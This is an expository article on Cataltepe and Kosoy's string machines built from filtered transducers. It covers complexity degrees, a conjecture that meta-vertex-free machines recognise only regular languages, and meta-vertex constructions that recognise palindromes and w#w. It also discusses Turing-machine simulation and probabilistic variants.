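The hardest problem comes with machines that build machines. A filtered transducer needs degrees for its outputs, so if it outputs string machines, each one needs a degree. For Kosoy's agenda, the degree should work as a description length and also limit how long the machine runs.

The simplest way to measure complexity is to count transducers, but Cataltepe and Kosoy reject this because it ignores their contents. In the first of her 2026 papers on sequence prediction, Kosoy later proved that a predictor can keep its mistakes roughly proportional to a sequence's complexity exactly when simple sequences are rare enough. Specifically, the logarithm of their number must be at most roughly proportional to the permitted complexity. Counting only transducers fails this condition because any string can be written into a single transducer's recipe, which makes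 every string equally simple.

Cataltepe and Kosoy's second option is to add up the sizes of the transducers' tables of transitions and recipes. This works as a description length, but it doesn't limit running time. For example, a small transducer can write one letter-doubling transducer for each letter it reads, and a meta-vertex can run the resulting chain on a string of ten letters. The chain's IPD is about 10 million if the small transducer reads 20 letters and more than 10^31 if it reads 100, but the machine's description is the same in both cases. One could allow only chains that meet conditions like those of Proposition 3, but that would impose the limit from outside, and Kosoy wanted it to follow from the way the parts combine.

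Kosoy has since found measures with this property for simpler objects. When a sequence has a short straight-line program, her predictor needs little memory, and each prediction takes time polynomial in that memory. In the third paper of the series, she describes a sequence by repeatedly interleaving shorter ones. The predictor is again efficient, although its memory grows exponentially with the number of different interleaving patterns the language permits. Both measures apply to fixed sequences, which don't build or run anything.

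For string machines, Cataltepe and Kosoy propose using a polynomial as the degree. A transducer would have degree *ax* + *b* if it turns an input of size *x* into an output of size at most *ax* + *b*. The degree of a chain would be found by substituting each polynomial into the next instead of adding them. A chain of twenty transducers that each double the size of their input would then have degree 2^20 · *x*, which reflects the exponential growth in output size that the sum of the tables misses.

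But the order of substitution matters. If one transducer doubles its input and another adds three letters, doubling first gives 2*x* + 3, and adding first gives 2(*x* + 3) = 2*x* + 6. The theory of filtered categories relies on the order making no difference. Suppose *f*₁ and then *f*₂ run on one wire while *g*₁ and then *g*₂ run on another beside it. One can compose each wire first and then place the results side by side, or place *f*₁ beside *g*₁ and *f*₂ beside *g*₂ and then compose the two rows. Both methods give the same diagram but combine the four degrees in different orders. Adding the degrees gives the same total either way, but substituting polynomials may give different results. The definition of a filtered transducer requires filtered sets to form a symmetric monoidal category, and with substitution they no longer do.

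Variables that hold machines complicate this further, because their degrees would have the form *ay* + *bx* + *c*, where *y* is a placeholder for the polynomial of an unknown machine. Each higher level of machines that build machines would add another placeholder, and Cataltepe and Kosoy could not say which placeholder a new polynomial should replace.

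## What can these machines recognise?

A string machine recognises a language if it finishes in an accepting state for exactly the strings in that language. Finite automata recognise only regular languages. String machines can also reverse strings, copy them and pass them from one transducer to the next, so they might recognise more. Cataltepe and Kosoy study whether they do in the case of finite-state string machines, in which each transducer has finitely many states for every object of its input category.

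Each transducer is assumed to read from a "tape category", which is built from a single object and finitely many basic boxes. Each box has a positive degree and a fixed number of wires going in and out. Strings are the case where every box is a letter with one wire in and one wire out.

### Comparing two strings

Palindromes are strings that read the same in both directions. A transducer cannot recognise them by placing a reversed copy of the input beside the original and comparing the two letter by letter, because it has to respect the side-by-side product. When it reads two strings side by side, its state is a pair, and each string changes only its own half. The result is the same whichever string is read first, so no step can depend on two letters at once. Cataltepe and Kosoy compare this to running two separate automata and looking at their states at the end.

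Those final states carry too little information to show whether two strings are equal. If a transducer has two states for a single string, there are four functions from the set of states to itself, and each string induces one of them. At least two of the five strings *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab* and the empty string therefore induce the same function. Call them *u* and *v*. The transducer finishes in the same pair of states for *u* beside *u* as for *u* beside *v*, so it can't accept equal strings and reject unequal ones. The same argument applies to any number of states *m*, because there are only *m*^*m* functions but infinitely many strings.

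### The conjecture

Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that a machine recognises a regular language if it has no meta-vertex, reads one string and returns only a state, and all its transducers are finite-state and use tape categories for both input and output. If this is true, even a longer chain of these transducers could not recognise palindromes.

The main tool is Lemma 4 (3.4 in the paper), which concerns strings built from templates with at most one gap each. Starting with the empty string, one repeatedly puts the current string into a template's gap to get the next string. With the templates "gap, then *a*" and "*b*, then gap", for example, the string can grow at both ends. According to the lemma, a fixed amount of memory is enough to work out which state a given finite-state transducer would finish in after reading the string, however long it becomes.

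Adding a letter at the end is easy because it requires only the current state. Adding one at the front is harder because it changes the state from which the transducer reads everything else. Storing the final state for every possible starting state solves this. For the automaton that tracks even and odd, this is a table with two entries. A template without a gap starts the string over. The lemma also covers templates that split a wire into several branches, with the gap on one branch and fixed material on the others.

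The proof sketch for the conjecture uses the fact that a machine whose memory doesn't grow with its input can recognise only a regular language. By Proposition 1, a transducer can insert only a limited number of copies of its auxiliary inputs. Cataltepe and Kosoy argue that the degrees of the variables also limit the number of ways to arrange these copies, so the information needed to predict each transducer's state should stay bounded. They would then work backwards through the diagram to the original input. They hope that a bounded amount of information is still enough there, but they don't prove it.

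They also point to classical results about one-tape Turing machines, which read and write one cell at a time with a moving head. As *Theory of One Tape Linear Time Turing Machines* explains, Hennie proved that these machines recognise exactly the regular languages if they run in linear time. Kobayashi extended this to every running time that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*. This bound cannot be raised, because a one-tape machine can recognise the language of *n* *a*'s followed by *n* *b*'s, which is not regular, in time proportional to *n* log *n*. The IPD of a fixed string machine grows only linearly with its input, which makes the conjecture plausible.

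But a linear IPD doesn't guarantee linear time on a single tape. Hartmanis proved in 1968 that if a one-tape machine runs faster than *n* log *n*, its head crosses the boundary between any two cells only a bounded number of times (*Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013) gives the history). The head can therefore carry only a bounded amount of information from one part of the tape to another. A simple simulation of a string machine writes the first transducer's output after the input and goes back for each new letter, so it crosses the end of the input about *n* times. With 1,000 letters and trips of about 1,000 cells, it takes around a million steps, whereas *n* log₂ *n* is about 10,000.

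### Collapsing a chain into one automaton

A more direct argument seems to prove the conjecture. It appears in neither the post nor the paper, though it builds on the table of starting and final states from Lemma 4. Suppose one transducer writes a string and a second transducer reads it. The contents of each variable in the first transducer induce a function from the second transducer's states to themselves, and one can store this function instead of the contents. The first transducer updates a variable by joining fixed pieces and old variables, so composing the functions of those parts gives the new function.

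There are only finitely many functions from a finite set to itself, and the first transducer has finitely many states and variables. A single finite automaton can therefore track the first transducer's state and one function for each variable, and these determine where the second transducer finishes.

For example, suppose the first transducer reverses a string and the second tests whether a string begins with *ab*. The test has four states: "start", "seen *a*", "yes" and "no". It never leaves "yes" or "no", so only its results from the other two states matter. If the input is *bba*, they change as follows:

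| Letter read | Contents of the variable | Result from "start" | Result from "seen *a*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | start | seen *a* |
| *b* | *b* | no | yes |
| *b* | *bb* | no | yes |
| *a* | *abb* | yes | no |

Each row can be computed from the one above without looking at the variable. In the last row, the new *a* takes the test from "start" to "seen *a*", and the previous row maps "seen *a*" to "yes", so the reversed string passes the test. Only five of the 256 functions from four states to four states occur here, so an automaton with five states can replace both transducers. It accepts exactly the strings that end in *ba*.

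A longer chain can be reduced by working backwards from the end. The last two transducers collapse into a finite automaton, which then serves as the second transducer for the one before it, and so on back to the input. If a wire splits, the automaton stores the effect of the wire's contents on every transducer that may read them later, and the number of combinations is still finite. The argument extends to other tape categories because transducers respect both composition and the side-by-side product.

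The direct argument doesn't use degrees. If a variable doubles, one composes its function with itself. Two freely copying transducers in a row can write more than any single transducer could, but they can't recognise anything beyond the regular languages. Cataltepe and Kosoy observe that the conjecture would follow if one could always merge two finite-state transducers into one. The direct argument shows that a weaker condition is enough for recognition.

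Automata theorists already use the same idea. In *Expressiveness of streaming string transducers*, Alur and Černý merge two copyless transducers by storing a summary for each variable of the first. The summary records where the second transducer would finish after reading the variable, and how the second transducer's variables would change. Alur and colleagues later repaired the construction and separated these two parts. Recognition needs only the part about states. In *Equivalence Problems for Tree Transducers* (2014), Maneth gives a similar proof for trees and for transducers that may copy. If an automaton can test the output of such a transducer, another automaton can perform the same test directly on the input, and its states are again functions on the first automaton's states. *Polyregular Functions* (2018) has a similar result for a class of string functions whose output may grow polynomially.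 None of these results is about string machines as such.

There is a second route for filtered transducers on strings. Filiot and Reynier prove in *Copyful Streaming String Transducers* that a transducer with free copying has a copyless equivalent exactly when its output length is at most linear in its input length. Proposition 2 guarantees this linear limit if the auxiliary inputs are fixed. One can then replace each transducer in a chain with a copyless one and merge them all.

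### Palindromes with one meta-vertex

A meta-vertex makes the machines more powerful, and Cataltepe and Kosoy use one to recognise palindromes. For each letter *α*, they define a transducer *T*_*α* that removes the first letter of a string if that letter is *α*, and otherwise outputs a failure mark, *r*. Another transducer reads the input and writes *T*_*α* for each letter *α* it reads, placing each new one in front of the others. The meta-vertex then runs this chain on the original input.

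If the input is *aba*, the chain is *T*_*a*, *T*_*b*, *T*_*a*. It shortens *aba* to *ba*, then to *a*, and then to the empty string, so the machine accepts. If the input is *abb*, the chain is *T*_*b*, *T*_*b*, *T*_*a*. The first transducer reads an *a* instead of a *b* and outputs *r*. The other two read *r* instead of a letter, so they also output *r*, and the machine rejects. For a palindrome of *n* letters, the small transducers read *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 letters in total, or 500,500 when *n* is 1,000.

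No finite automaton can recognise palindromes. It would need a different state after each of the strings *ab*, *aab*, *aaab* and so on, because each needs a different number of *a*'s added to make it a palindrome.

Palindromes form a context-free language, which means they can be generated by a grammar whose rules replace a placeholder with a fixed expression, regardless of what surrounds it. For palindromes over two letters, one placeholder *S* is enough. It can become *aSa*, *bSb*, *a*, *b* or nothing, so *S* can become *aSa*, and replacing the inner *S* with *b* gives *aba*. Equivalently, a context-free language is one that a finite automaton can recognise using a stack, a memory of unlimited height where it can access only the top item.

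A stack automaton may have to guess, for example, where the middle of the string is. *Intersection and Union Hierarchies of Deterministic Context-Free Languages and Pumping Lemmas* (2021) includes a proof that the language of palindromes isn't even a finite union of languages that stack automata can recognise without guessing. The string machine for palindromes never guesses, so one meta-vertex is enough for a string machine to recognise a language that no deterministic stack automaton can.

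### Beyond context-free languages

Cataltepe and Kosoy did not prove an upper limit on what machines with meta-vertices can recognise. They thought these machines probably recognise only some of the context-free languages, because the number of levels is bounded. This guess appears to be wrong even at level 1.

The counterexample uses an equality test that Kosoy described in a reply under her 2023 post. A transducer reads a string *x* and writes a small letter-removing transducer for each letter, this time in the original order. It ends the chain with a transducer that checks whether any letters are left. A meta-vertex runs the chain on a second string, *y*, which passes only if it equals *x*. This machine is at level 1, like the one that shortened *catnip*.

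Kosoy's test takes two separate strings, but a small change makes it work on two parts of the same string, separated by a marker, #. The resulting machine accepts exactly the strings of the form *w*#*w*. Neither her reply nor the work with Cataltepe makes this change. One transducer builds the chain from the letters before the marker and ignores the rest. Another outputs the letters after the marker, or *r* if the input doesn't contain exactly one marker. The meta-vertex runs the chain on this output. With *ab*#*ab*, the chain reduces *ab* to *b* and then to nothing, so the machine accepts. It rejects *ab*#*ba* because the first transducer in the chain fails, and *ab*#*abb* because a letter is left over.

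The construction fits the paper's definitions. Both transducers that read the input need only a few states, a wire may split to supply them both, and the chain is at level 0. They also satisfy the degree rule if the degree of a chain is the sum of the degrees of its parts. On the input *ab*#*a*, *T*_*b* receives an empty string and never leaves its starting state, so its variable must contain *r* from the beginning, or the machine would wrongly accept.

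The strings *w*#*w* don't form a context-free language. By the pumping lemma, a standard result about such languages, every long enough string in a context-free language contains two pieces that one can repeat together any number of times without leaving the language. At least one piece is non-empty, and both fit into a stretch of some fixed length. Let *n* be larger than this length, and take the string that has *n* *a*'s and then *n* *b*'s on each side of the marker. If a piece contains the marker, repeating it produces more than one marker. If only one side contains non-empty pieces, only that side grows, so the sides no longer match. Otherwise the pieces are on opposite sides of the marker and close to it, so repeating them adds *b*'s to the left side and *a*'s to the right, and again the sides differ. In all three cases the new string is outside the language, which contradicts the lemma.

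The guess also conflicts with the way string machines combine. Two machines can run on copies of the same input, and a final automaton can accept only if both do. One level-1 machine can check that a string has as many *a*'s as *b*'s by writing a transducer that removes one *b* for each *a*. Another can compare the *b*'s with the *c*'s. With a check on the order of the letters, they recognise the strings of *n* *a*'s, then *n* *b*'s, then *n* *c*'s, which form another standard example of a language that isn't context-free.

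A machine with a finite level always stops, so an algorithm can decide any language it recognises. No published result gives a tighter limit or shows whether level 2 is more powerful than level 1.

### Several tapes and Turing machines

Kosoy also claimed that one level is enough to simulate any multi-tape automaton, which reads several strings with a separate head on each. A small diagram carries out one step of the automaton, and moves a head forward by deleting the first letter of its string. Another transducer writes a chain of copies of this diagram, one for each letter in all the strings, and a meta-vertex runs the chain on the original strings. If every step moves at least one head forward, the chain is long enough to read every letter.

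If every tape holds the same string, this is an automaton with several heads on one string. *Multi-Head Finite Automata* (2009) reports that when the heads can only move forward, each additional head makes the automata more powerful. The proof uses strings divided into an even number of blocks, where the first block equals the last, the second equals the second to last, and so on. With two blocks, these are the strings *w*#*w* again, except that the marker may differ. If Kosoy's claim is right, string machines at level 1 can recognise anything that automata with forward-moving heads can, however many heads the automata have.

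Kosoy claimed that string machines with no limit on their level can simulate any Turing machine. Her construction uses a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can simulate Turing machines. The automaton is a row of cells, each of which repeatedly changes according to its own state and its neighbours' states. A transducer calculates the next row, and the equality test compares it with the current one. If the rows are equal, the computation is over and another automaton reads off the answer. If they differ, a transducer writes a new copy of the whole machine, and a meta-vertex runs it on the new row.

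Kosoy admitted that she had cheated, because this construction runs into the same obstacle as her endless loop. To get around it, she proposed having the transducer produce an arrow that converts transducers into diagrams, then feeding the transducer to that arrow. This workaround relies on closed categories, where Myers found the error, so the claim still lacks a complete proof.

### Machines that use chance

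A learner would need a random version of Kosoy's machines for uncertain hypotheses, which she calls "monadic". A monad here is a systematic way to turn a set of definite results into a set of uncertain ones. In her main example, an uncertain result is a binary tree with a definite result at the end of each branch. The machine reads a random bit at each fork to choose left or right, so a result two forks down has probability 1/4.

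To combine two uncertain results, one overlays their trees, so that the same random bits determine both. If two copies of a subroutine each return 0 or 1 according to the first random bit, the combined tree returns two 0s or two 1s, each with probability 1/2, whereas independent copies would disagree half the time. In another version of the example, labels on the forks specify which of several streams of random bits to read.

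Cataltepe and Kosoy proved nothing about the running time of these machines or the languages they recognise. They suggest starting with weighted transducers, which attach a number, such as a probability, to each transition. Researchers know some conditions under which a weighted transducer has a deterministic equivalent, and similar conditions for string machines might limit the computation needed to calculate the probabilities of different outputs. Limiting the time of each run wouldn't be enough, because a machine that reads one random bit for each of 30 letters has more than a billion possible runs, even though each takes only 30 steps.

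The argument for regular languages also doesn't apply if a machine accepts a string whenever the probability of finishing in an accepting state is above some threshold. For example, suppose an automaton reads binary digits and has two states, 0 and 1, where 0 is the starting state and 1 is the accepting state. For each digit it tosses a fair coin. On heads it moves to the state with the same name as the digit, and on tails it stays where it is. The probability that it finishes in state 1, written in binary, is the input written backwards after the point. After it reads 011, for instance, the probability is 0.110 in binary, or 3/4. Each threshold between 0 and 1 therefore gives a different language. There are uncountably many thresholds but only countably many regular languages, so for most thresholds this two-state machine recognises a language that isn't regular.
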